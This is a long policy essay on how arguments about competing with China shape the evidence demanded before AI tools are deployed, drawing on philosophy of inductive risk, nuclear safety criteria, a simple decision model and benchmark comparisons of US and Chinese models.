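# How national competitiveness arguments affect the evidence required before AI is deployed

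## Background: competitiveness arguments and evidence before deployment

Politicians and technology companies often argue that their country must adopt artificial intelligence (AI) quickly or lose ground to a rival. When Americans make this argument, the rival is nearly always China. The argument bears on the old regulatory question of what someone has to show about a product before it reaches the people it may harm.

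*America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House's programme for speeding up the development and use of AI, described health care as "especially slow to adopt" the technology and recommended a "try-first" culture across American industry. By contrast, federal law requires a company with a new drug to run controlled trials in patients, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must accept the results before the company may sell the drug.

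The White House gave several reasons for slow adoption, including complex regulation, distrust or poor understanding of the technology, and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. The last is a complaint about too little guidance. The first remedy on its list was the regulatory sandbox, which lets firms use a product on real people under relaxed rules and some supervision. Agencies such as the FDA would make the sandboxes possible, and participants would commit to sharing their data and results. The White House did not propose to abolish medical regulation, and firms would still produce evidence, though much of it only once the tool was in use.

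Much of the AI in dispute is language models or products that run on them. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is typically a language model with tools, such as a web browser or an email account, that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A frontier model is among the most generally capable at a given time, so it can lose the label within months.

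Reading the code of an advanced AI system reveals little about how it will behave. In the research section of its Action Plan, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House wrote that engineers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. Evidence about these systems therefore has to come largely from trying them out, either before or after people depend on them.

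### The five parts of an evidentiary bar

The evidentiary bar is what someone must show before a system may be used. It has five parts: who must show it, what kind of evidence counts, how much is needed, when it is due, and who judges it. For example, before selling a new drug, the manufacturer must convince the FDA that it is safe and effective, with controlled trials that meet the legal test of "substantial evidence". A government can change any one of these parts without changing the others. The changes below are hypothetical.

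| Part of the bar | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Who must show it | A vendor no longer has to show that its tutoring program is safe; a school that wants to refuse the program has to show harm. |
| What kind of evidence | A score on a set of exam questions replaces a trial with patients. |
| How much | Results from one hospital suffice where the regulator used to want results from five. |
| When | A firm reports its product's error rate after a year of use instead of before the first sale. |
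| Who judges | The vendor certifies its own product, where an outside laboratory used to do so. |

Calls to cut red tape rarely specify which requirements should be removed. In the Action Plan, the White House told federal agencies to find and then revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". Which rules this covers depends on the word "unnecessarily", but the recommendation includes no test for it. Requiring a company to fill in the same form twice and requiring it to run a trial both slow deployment, but only the trial produces knowledge about the product.

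A sandbox mainly changes when evidence is collected. It replaces some pre-deployment evidence (trials, tests or reviews completed before a system goes into use) with post-deployment evidence (data on benefits and harms from actual use). Neither can fully replace the other. Trials before deployment are usually small and can miss rare harms. Data from actual use can reveal those harms, but only after they have happened to someone. How much that matters depends on reversibility, the extent to which an institution can undo a deployment and its effects once it finds a problem.

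### Competition, races and specific threats

Competitiveness framing presents a decision about AI mainly as a matter of the country's standing against its rivals. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, used it when he warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote the line in *The AI Race Isn't Real* as a rare case of agreement between the parties. Schumer's warning is severe, but he doesn't identify a point at which one country will have won for good, and a country that has fallen behind may catch up.

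Race framing, the stronger form of the competitiveness argument, assumes that one side will win and that speed will decide which. The White House opened the Action Plan by describing AI as a race for "global dominance", and then compared this race to the one to the Moon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took the same view of military AI in a January 2026 memo, writing that "speed wins".

The difference matters for testing because the two forms imply different losses from deploying after a test instead of now, including any loss of position against a rival. If standing is a matter of degree, a six-month trial sets a country back by a limited amount, and an official can weigh that loss against what the trial is likely to reveal. If the winner takes everything, the loss has no obvious limit, and an official who believes that six months could decide the race will think hardly any trial is worth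 the delay.

A national-security claim about a specific threat differs from a general competitiveness argument. The policy paper *2028* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, makes such a claim. It describes Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview as able to discover software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure. Officials can examine this claim because it concerns a known capability in the hands of a known actor. If it holds up, it is a reason to repair vulnerable software quickly or to restrict exports of computer chips, but it has no bearing on whether a reading tutor works in primary schools.

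These categories describe arguments, and one speaker may use all of them. In the same paper, Anthropic relied on competitiveness framing throughout but objected to the word "race", arguing that it wrongly suggests a finish line.

### Building AI and adopting it

A country can lead in building AI models and lag in using them, or the reverse. People often conflate the two in public debate. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned in June 2026 that the United States could lose a lead over China of six to nine months through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). If that figure describes a lead in models, most of the testing that hospitals and schools do has little direct effect on it. For example, a hospital that spends a year checking a program for reading X-rays does not delay the training of frontier models.

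A race between AI laboratories is a reason to hurry AI into clinics only if national standing also depends on how fast ordinary institutions adopt it. The White House supplied this premise in the Action Plan, where it wrote that the bottleneck is not necessarily the supply of models or tools but their "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organisations. It also asked the Defense Department to keep comparing how far American, competing and hostile security establishments have adopted AI. Others do not state the premise. For example, Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, praised the plan for its mission to win the race and to "accelerate the development and use of AI", in a statement archived by the American Presidency Project.

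The premise that adoption matters to national competitiveness has some basis. Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: model intelligence, domestic adoption, distribution abroad, and political resilience. It ranks intelligence first, but also argues that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Adoption also brings in revenue that helps pay for the next model.

The available evidence on Chinese policy also fits a contest over adoption better than a contest to build the most powerful system. In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the news publication Transformer points out that China's main national blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, concerns the spread of AI through existing industries and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Transformer offers this as evidence against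 the idea of an AI race. It is good evidence against a race to AGI, but weaker evidence against the claim that countries compete in putting AI to use, which is the claim that matters for schools and hospitals.

### How the framing developed

American fears of losing to China in AI date from July 2017, when China's State Council issued a national plan for the technology. In DigiChina's translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and speaks of building a first-mover advantage. It wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also wanted AI to be widely used in education and medical care. In the same plan, the State Council wrote of the need to "minimize risk",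 and its goals for 2025 included the ability to assess and control the security of AI.

American companies soon cited the rivalry with China to argue against regulation at home. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The argument had official backing by 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that "delaying AI adoption will push all of the risk onto the next generation". Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* criticizes this passage.

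President Biden's administration drew different conclusions from the same rivalry with China. In October 2022 it began restricting China's access to advanced chips. A year later Biden signed an executive order that, in Arbel and Tokson's description, imposed basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies. For more than a year, the administration was alarmed about China while also demanding more information from American developers.

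President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The new order did not separately require anyone to consider what an old rule had revealed about the safety of AI systems, although the policy's stated aims include "human flourishing", which could be stretched to cover it.

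The same order commissioned the Action Plan, which followed in July. In December, Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), aimed at state AI laws. It opens by linking American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains".

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. The next day, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some guardrails were possible but named none, and he did not explain what winning would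 mean. Later that month, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the administration and its allies as "lonely in their insistence" on acceleration without ground rules from governments.

### Users and critics

Members of both parties in Congress use the framing, from Schumer to the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle" developers with European-style regulation. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, takes a middle position: he wants "some guardrails" but fears losing the American edge. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), industry witnesses pressed the argument at the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, and several senators took it up.

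OpenAI made the competitiveness argument in its March 2025 proposals for the Action Plan. It wanted to protect people's freedom to use AI from both "autocratic powers" and "layers of laws and bureaucracy", treating foreign dictatorships and domestic regulation as threats to the same freedom. Opponents of California's bill SB 1047 used the argument directly against requirements for pre-deployment evidence. The bill, which the state legislature took up in 2024, would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. A campaign website that received money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer.

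Anthropic is a less clear case because it invokes China mainly to support export controls. Its 2026 paper warned that a close contest would push companies to release products without "prudent pre-deployment safety measures". Amodei has also called for a slower pace, but according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), he would have the United States slow down only so far as China cannot catch up.

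One of the best-known critics is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's history draws on a paper he co-wrote, so the two should not count as independent sources. China's State Council was writing about international competition in AI in 2017, but Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes only the strong form of the race.

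Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the use of national-security rhetoric to hold off rules a "Regulation Sacrifice". Several critics point to the commercial interests of those who promote the race. Arbel and Tokson object mainly to the framing's effect on ordinary policy analysis. They accept that an American lead in AI is worth having, but in their view it is like a lead in any other competitive industry. They think governments should weigh it against the harms of an unregulated market, as they already do for cars and prescription drugs.

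## How much evidence a deployment decision needs

Arbel and Tokson propose weighing a national lead in AI against the harms of a product. To do this, officials need a way to decide how much evidence about the product is enough. Testing never makes it certain that a tool is safe, so at some point someone has to stop testing and decide whether to deploy it.

### The cost of being wrong

Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how sure we need to be before accepting a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be. One of his examples was the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient. We should be very confident before accepting this, because a mistake could kill. An inspector needs much less confidence to pass a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles on the basis of a sample. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan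 Project scientists had required themselves to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the problem that way.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term that Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, traces to Carl Hempel. When the hypothesis is that an AI tool works and is safe, an official can mistakenly approve a tool that hurts people or hold back one that would have helped them. A stricter standard of proof reduces harmful approvals but increases needless refusals. How strict it should be depends on how bad each mistake is, and data about the tool cannot settle that alone. The competitiveness argument is that holding back a good tool does more harm than it seems to, because a rival gains in the meantime. That is a legitimate kind of reason for accepting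 weaker evidence, but it doesn't establish how much weaker the evidence can be.

Douglas's main example is testing whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. If toxicologists set a lax standard for statistical significance, dioxins will look more dangerous than they are, and industry will pay for needless regulation. A strict standard makes the chemicals look safer than they are, which harms public health. Within a given experiment, researchers can make one error less likely only by making the other more likely. To reduce both, they need a better experiment, such as one with more animals, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million in the 1990s.

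The same trade-off arises when researchers decide what counts as a bad result. Pathologists examined a set of rat liver slides from a 1978 Dow Chemical study three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. Seven pathologists made the last count in 1990, at the paper industry's request. They could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they took a majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation as a result. A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers. People who test AI systems make a similar choice when they decide whether a partly wrong answer counts as an error, and a vendor that certifies its own product has an interest in being lenient.

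Some philosophers reply that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let officials decide whether that is good enough. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which requires the same sort of judgement. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. The dispute matters less for deployment, because somebody has to approve or refuse the tool and, in doing so, judges at least implicitly how serious each possible mistake would be.

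### How safe is safe enough

The American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to express acceptable risk in numbers in his 1969 paper *Social benefit versus technological risk*. He assumed that society had found, by trial and error, acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and accidental deaths, so accident records would reveal them. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that the risk they accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit.

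Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's own data. They found that accepted risk rose with roughly the second power of the benefit for voluntary activities and the sixth power for involuntary ones, though the involuntary curve was based on only three data points. Starr had put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen concluded that the results were too sensitive to their assumptions. The distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk still seems sound, and it matters for AI because patients and pupils rarely choose the software their hospital or school uses.

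Starr's early work also drew criticism for its treatment of uncertainty. He had judged nuclear plants against the deaths associated with conventional electricity, which were four a year for each million-kilowatt power station. By that standard, a nuclear accident that caused ten fatal cancers would be tolerable every two and a half years. The Washington Post's *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution* (1970) objected that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500. With those figures, the tolerable interval between accidents could be anything from 15 months to 125 years. The column called for shifting the burden of risk for untried technologies from consumers to the technologies' sponsors.

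For nuclear power, Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, later proposed two limits on the risk to each person:

- an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths a year, or one in 10,000, which is comparable to the risks of routine living;
- a design target of 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million, which is about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards.

The gap between the target and the upper bound was a margin for error. Engineers could only estimate a plant's risk from its design, and a plant built to meet the target could turn out far more dangerous than they had calculated and still stay within the upper bound. RAND, a research organisation that compared about 90 proposed reactor safety criteria in the early 1980s, thought a 10,000-fold gap might cancel out the benefit of having a number at all. It also found that the reactors then in operation met some of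 the proposed limits on core melts and failed others, so whether they were "safe enough" depended on which limit was used.

Starr believed that technologists in a democracy should estimate risks and let others decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that he held this view during a nuclear arms race, and that governments have not agreed on comparable safety limits for AI. The precedent shows that a country can set safety limits while facing a dangerous rival, though Starr proposed his for civilian power stations, where the rivalry mattered less than for weapons.

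Limits of this kind are hard to apply to AI because they would require so much evidence. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a product kills fewer than one user in 10,000 a year, a tester needs about 30,000 person-years of use without a death. Showing that it meets Starr's design target would take about 300 million person-years. Nuclear engineers avoided this problem by calculating the risk from the failure rates of a plant's parts. Nobody can yet do that for a language model, so no feasible trial could show that a model by itself meets the design target. A hospital that wanted that level of safety would have to restrict what the model can do or have people check its output.

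### A model of the deployment decision

A simple model shows how a rival changes the amount of evidence worth collecting. Suppose a health ministry is considering an AI tool. With probability *p* the tool works and brings a benefit *B*; otherwise it fails and causes a loss *H*. If the ministry deploys now and the tool works, it also gains *R* from the extra months of use and any advantage over a rival country. Alternatively, the ministry can pay *c* for a reliable test and deploy the tool only if it passes.

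The table gives the expected value of each choice, meaning the average result weighted by probability. It uses *p* = 0.6, *B* = 10 and *c* = 1. The units are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes of the values matter.

| Choice | Expected value | If failure costs 20 | If failure costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | *p*(*B* + *R*) − (1 − *p*)*H* | 0.6*R* − 2 | 0.6*R* + 5.2 |
| Test first | *pB* − *c* | 5 | 5 |
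| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a failure causes a loss of 20, deploying now is better than never deploying once *R*, the value of being early, exceeds 3.3, but it is better than testing first only once *R* exceeds 11.7. When *R* is 8, for example, deploying now has an expected value of 2.8, compared with 5 for testing first and 0 for never deploying.

Race arguments often compare deploying now with never deploying, as in the warning that a country will lose to China if it does not adopt AI. Even if that warning is correct, it is not a reason to skip testing, because a country that tests a tool first still adopts it, only later. To justify skipping the test, an advocate has to show that the delay itself does enough damage.

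The benefit *B* drops out of the comparison between deploying now and testing first, since a good tool brings that benefit either way. Skipping the test is better only if the expected gain from being early plus the money saved on the test exceeds the expected harm, or *pR* + *c* > (1 − *p*)*H*. The promise that AI will transform medicine is therefore a reason to use a good tool eventually, but it supports skipping the test only to the extent that patients lose something while they wait. If the tool's benefit of 10 is spread evenly over ten years and the test takes six months, patients lose half a unit by waiting. The remaining 11.2 units, more than the tool's entire benefit, would have to come from something else, such as national standing.

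The model also quantifies Rudner's point. If no test is available and deploying early brings no gain, the ministry should deploy only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the tool works. If the loss from failure were 200 instead of 20, it would need to be about 95% sure. An advantage over a rival lowers the requirement. With a loss of 20 and *R* at 10, the ministry needs to be only 50% sure. If a cheap, reliable test is available, the ministry should be far more confident before skipping it. It would need to be 95% sure if deploying early brought no gain, and 63% sure with *R* at 10.

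### When harm can be caught early

Deploying now can be better than testing first when failures are reversible. Suppose that staff notice failures quickly and can undo most of the damage, so that a failure does harm of 2 instead of 20. Deploying now is then worth 5.2 even if being early brings no benefit, against 5 for testing first, because the test would reduce the value by 1 and prevent an expected harm of only 0.8. A program that drafts minutes for people who attended the meeting might be such a case. Here the critics of slow approval are right, and their argument doesn't depend on competition with China.

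The case for testing when failure costs 20 depends on the harm being irreversible and the test being reliable. If the test wrongly fails a tenth of good tools and wrongly passes a tenth of bad ones, the value of testing first drops from 5 to 3.6, and deploying now is the better choice once *R* exceeds 9.3. With error rates of a quarter, that threshold falls to 5.8. Poor reliability is therefore a better argument for skipping a test than slowness is, although it is also a reason to pay for a better one.

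Test results can also go out of date when a vendor updates its model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of how fast to develop frontier AI, accounts for this by assuming that safety knowledge loses a share of its value with each gain in capability. It finds that learning more about safety before going ahead is not always best, partly because stronger models may make safety research more productive. But waiting for those gains leaves people unprotected from earlier hazards, and learning first is best when research productivity stays constant and the knowledge carries over fully to later models. A hospital or school may learn little about the current version of a model from a test of last year's.

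The model also leaves out the possibility that an early failure weakens the country against its rival. This may well happen, as Khlaaf and West argue about military AI, and the loss should be counted in *H*. Averages like these are also a poor guide when the possible harm is very large or permanent for a whole society.

### Evidence from actual use

Evidence gathered after deployment can replace a trial when problems show up quickly. A shop learns within days if its chatbot is giving customers the wrong refunds. But a school may need years to find out whether a tutoring program has weakened its pupils' writing, and by then several year groups will have used it.

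The evidence also has to show what the tool caused. If every hospital in a country starts using a new tool in the same month and deaths then fall, the reason may be the tool or a mild winter. To separate the two, researchers need a comparison group of similar hospitals not yet using it.

Evidence gathered after deployment is of little use unless the institution has the legal authority and the practical means to withdraw the tool. A hospital that has signed a five-year contract and dismissed the staff who used to do the work will find it hard to switch the tool off, even if it performs badly. Regulators who authorise a medical product in an emergency rely on a similar power to revoke the authorisation.

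A staggered rollout can provide the comparison group and make withdrawal easier. For example, a health service could draw lots to decide the order in which its 200 hospitals receive a tool. Twenty hospitals would start in January, and groups of 60 would follow in April, July and October. Those still waiting would carry on as before and serve as the comparison group. Because the order is random, the early hospitals should not differ systematically from the late ones, as they might if the keenest or best-run went first. The health service would decide before January what to measure and which results would stop the rollout. Statisticians call this design a stepped-wedge trial.

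To include this option in the model, suppose that a tenth of the hospitals start at once, that their experience reliably reveals whether the tool works, and that collecting the data costs 0.5, half the cost of the separate test. Also suppose that harm and the gain from being early are proportional to the number of hospitals using the tool. With the cost of failure at 20, the staggered rollout is worth 4.7 + 0.06*R*, and it is the best choice when *R* is between 5 and about 12.4. The ministry should test first if *R* is below that range and deploy everywhere at once if *R* is above it. A staggered rollout is therefore a good alternative to giving up on evidence for an official who believes that speed has some value but cannot show that it is enormous.

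A large first wave also helps researchers detect rare harms. If a tool injures one patient in 1,000, a trial with 300 patients has a 74% chance of recording no injuries. In a first wave of 10,000 patients, researchers would expect about ten injuries. Patients in the first wave should know that the tool is still on trial, because some of them would be injured. A staggered rollout does little about harms that develop slowly, unless the gaps between groups are long enough for those harms to appear.

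Two theoretical papers support starting small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a limited pilot or wait. Full deployment brings immediate value but risks leaving the firm with a system that is soon obsolete. When a pilot teaches the firm enough about its own needs, the best plan is to experiment early and commit later. Faster progress in AI can make it sensible to delay full deployment and can make experiments more valuable, contrary to the common view that rapid progress is a reason to adopt everything at once. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, considers only the deploying firm's interests, so the result does not depend on concern for public safety.

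*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) recommends that regulators set speed limits on a technology and adapt them as evidence comes in. In its model, society learns about a technology both by using it, which is risky because it can't be undone, and by waiting, which is costly. Restraint now preserves the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. A health service could apply the same idea by capping the number of hospitals that use a tool and raising the cap as results arrive.

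The same paper argues that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, since more powerful systems had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. This is a fair point about the value of learning from use, but a good outcome does not prove that the decision was sound, because a gamble with a large possible loss often turns out well.

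### Who has to defend the guess

One objection to this model is that nobody knows the numbers. The framing may also determine the value people choose for *R*. Under race framing *R* has no obvious limit, so the model could make a political belief look like the result of a calculation. Starr's work gives some support to this worry. He attached caveats to his formulas, but Otway and Cohen noted that others sometimes treated the formulas almost as laws of human behaviour.

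The objection is a good reason not to trust precise answers, but the model still helps identify which guess an advocate has to defend. In the example, someone who wants to skip the test has to explain why being early is worth more than 11.7. That worth is the value of winning the race multiplied by how much deploying this one tool early raises the chance of winning, so a large prize is not enough by itself. If winning were worth a million units, early deployment would have to raise the chance by more than about one in 86,000. That is a small increase, but it is hard to say how early deployment of a program that teaches children to read would raise the chance at all.

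An advocate who never mentions a rival can reach the same conclusion by being optimistic about the tool. If the probability that it works is 0.9 instead of 0.6, deploying now beats testing first once *R* exceeds 1.1. A trial can check this optimism, and incident records can help check an estimate of *H*. But no trial of the tool can measure the value of being ahead of China, so advocates have to justify that number some other way. Rudner warned that people who make such value decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" still make them, but nobody can examine their reasons.

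## The competitiveness argument, premise by premise

At its strongest, the argument for skipping a test on competitive grounds has five premises:

1. A country's position in AI matters greatly to its security and prosperity.
2. Requiring evidence before deployment causes delay.
3. Delay in the sector in question weakens the country's position.
4. That loss outweighs the harm that testing would prevent.
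5. Institutions can correct their mistakes later.

If any of the first four premises fails, competition gives no reason to ask for less evidence. The fifth makes the fourth easier to accept, because reversible harm counts for less.

Senator Cruz's objection to European-style regulation rests mainly on the second premise. So does Vice President JD Vance's warning at a Paris summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Vance has also given a stark version of the first premise. Arbel and Tokson report that he worried Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if the United States paused AI for safety.

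Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made a more detailed case for the first premise. He told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, and that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. In a January 2025 essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek, he argued that a temporary lead could become a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better ones. If he is right, a few months could matter far more in AI than in other industries. But he did not conclude that developers should have to provide less evidence before deployment. In the same Senate testimony he asked for a system of testing and auditing powerful new models, and in the 2025 essay he argued for export controls.

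### The Regulation Sacrifice

The law professor Gilad Abiri takes the argument apart in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. His "Regulation Sacrifice" is the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight, so that a country should "win first and tidy up later". He finds three assumptions in it:

- **Durable lead:** a burst of speed without regulation produces a technological gap that rivals cannot quickly close.
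- **Low drag:** despite its name, this is the assumption that oversight slows developers enough to matter, so that removing it yields a real gain in speed.
- **Net strategic benefit:** reaching the frontier first adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri argues that all three premises are false, but he is arguing against an extreme position. Cruz and Vance object to heavy or excessive regulation, which leaves room for some regulation. An official can want to shorten a trial from twelve months to six without believing that speed is worth more than *any* reduction in risk. Abiri also writes mostly about the development of frontier models and says little about the third premise, which connects a particular hospital or school to the national contest.

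### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence against a durable lead comes from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though, by the figures Abiri cites, the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity, and its AI companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China.

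Several groups have measured the gap since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) again used Arena scores. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for AI standards and testing, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported on a British and American test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported an estimate by analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence.

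Two more estimates concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compares the cyber capabilities of open-weight and closed models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares the two groups on an index of general ability.

| Source | Date of estimate (2026) | What it covers | Chinese models' distance behind |
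|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | March | Votes on the best models' answers | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April | Cybersecurity, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | About 8 months |
| Shen | July | Cyberattack tasks | 32.2% for Kimi K3, 76.2% on average for top American models |
| China Daily | October | General benchmark scores | About 3% |
| Barry | October | Cybersecurity, open-weight models only | 6–7 months |
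| Raschka | December | General ability, open-weight models only | 93 days |

The percentages make the gap look smaller than the months do, partly because an Arena score has no natural zero. The 2.7% is a difference of 39 points, which by the usual formula for such ratings means voters would prefer the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, about 56% of the time. On CAISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had about three times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task.

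The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. V4 looked about two months behind the best American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's wider set. V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a university mathematics contest, which was evidently too easy to separate them. On a non-public test of translating programs between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 only 44%. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but it committed to its list of tests in advance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Moonshot likewise presented Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American models. Around the same time, government testers found it far behind at cyberattacks.

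Rankings also change with each model release. Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May, before DeepSeek's September model cut it to 3%. *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article on the same estimate from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that the 3% gap was between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, and that the analyst warned that such rankings change. Raschka adds that laboratories may have earlier reached the scores he compares, using models they have not released. As of late 2026, China's best public models appear to be roughly three to eight months behind. The longer estimates come from harder tests and from cybersecurity.

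These figures support Abiri's view that nobody has turned a head start in AI models into a permanent one. But American companies have usually been ahead because they keep releasing stronger models as Chinese companies catch up, so a lead can last for years even if it is small at any given moment. A small gap also gives some support to the people Abiri criticises. A six-month delay to a frontier model could put a country with a three-month lead behind, whereas a country with a five-year lead would still be well ahead.

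But going faster may not widen the gap, because AI knowledge leaks to competitors. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies also train their models on rivals' outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

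Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, very large investments and manufacturing skills that people cannot learn from a published paper. AI computing power resembles these technologies more than AI models do, so if any American lead lasts, it will probably be the one in computing power. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

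### Whether countries compete as firms do

The importance of national position also depends on the kind of rivalry. In *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession*, a 1994 essay in Foreign Affairs, the economist Paul Krugman argued that countries do not compete the way companies do. When Pepsi wins customers, Coca-Cola usually loses them, and a company that keeps losing eventually closes. Countries are also one another's customers and suppliers, so growth in Japan could make Americans better off. Krugman calculated that American living standards depended almost entirely on domestic productivity growth, rather than on how it compared with growth elsewhere.

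His point applies directly to much civilian AI. If hospitals in Shanghai learn to detect a cancer earlier, patients in Chicago lose nothing, and they gain once their own hospitals copy the method. An American hospital has reason to adopt a good tool because its patients will do better, and that reason would be just as strong if China had no AI at all. Delay still harms patients who go without a useful treatment, but medical regulators have always had to weigh that harm.

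Clyde Prestowitz, a former American trade negotiator, replied to Krugman that countries do compete for particular high-wage industries, such as aircraft manufacturing. Building AI models fits this description fairly well because it requires enormous investment and supports only a few leading companies. Chinese firms are also winning customers. China Daily reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in early October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. But Arbel and Tokson doubt that early success locks customers in, because customers can switch models when price or quality changes. In any case, this competition is between sellers. A school that tests a tutoring program before paying for it is a buyer, and its testing may push sellers to improve.

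Military rivalry is different because security is relative. A country that improves its missiles is still less safe if its enemy's missiles improve more. Krugman himself distinguished rivalry for status and power from living standards, so his essay gives no reason to dismiss an opponent's military gains. The first premise is therefore strongest for weapons, intelligence and cybersecurity. For civilian uses, it also requires that wide adoption leads to economic strength and that economic strength leads to national power.

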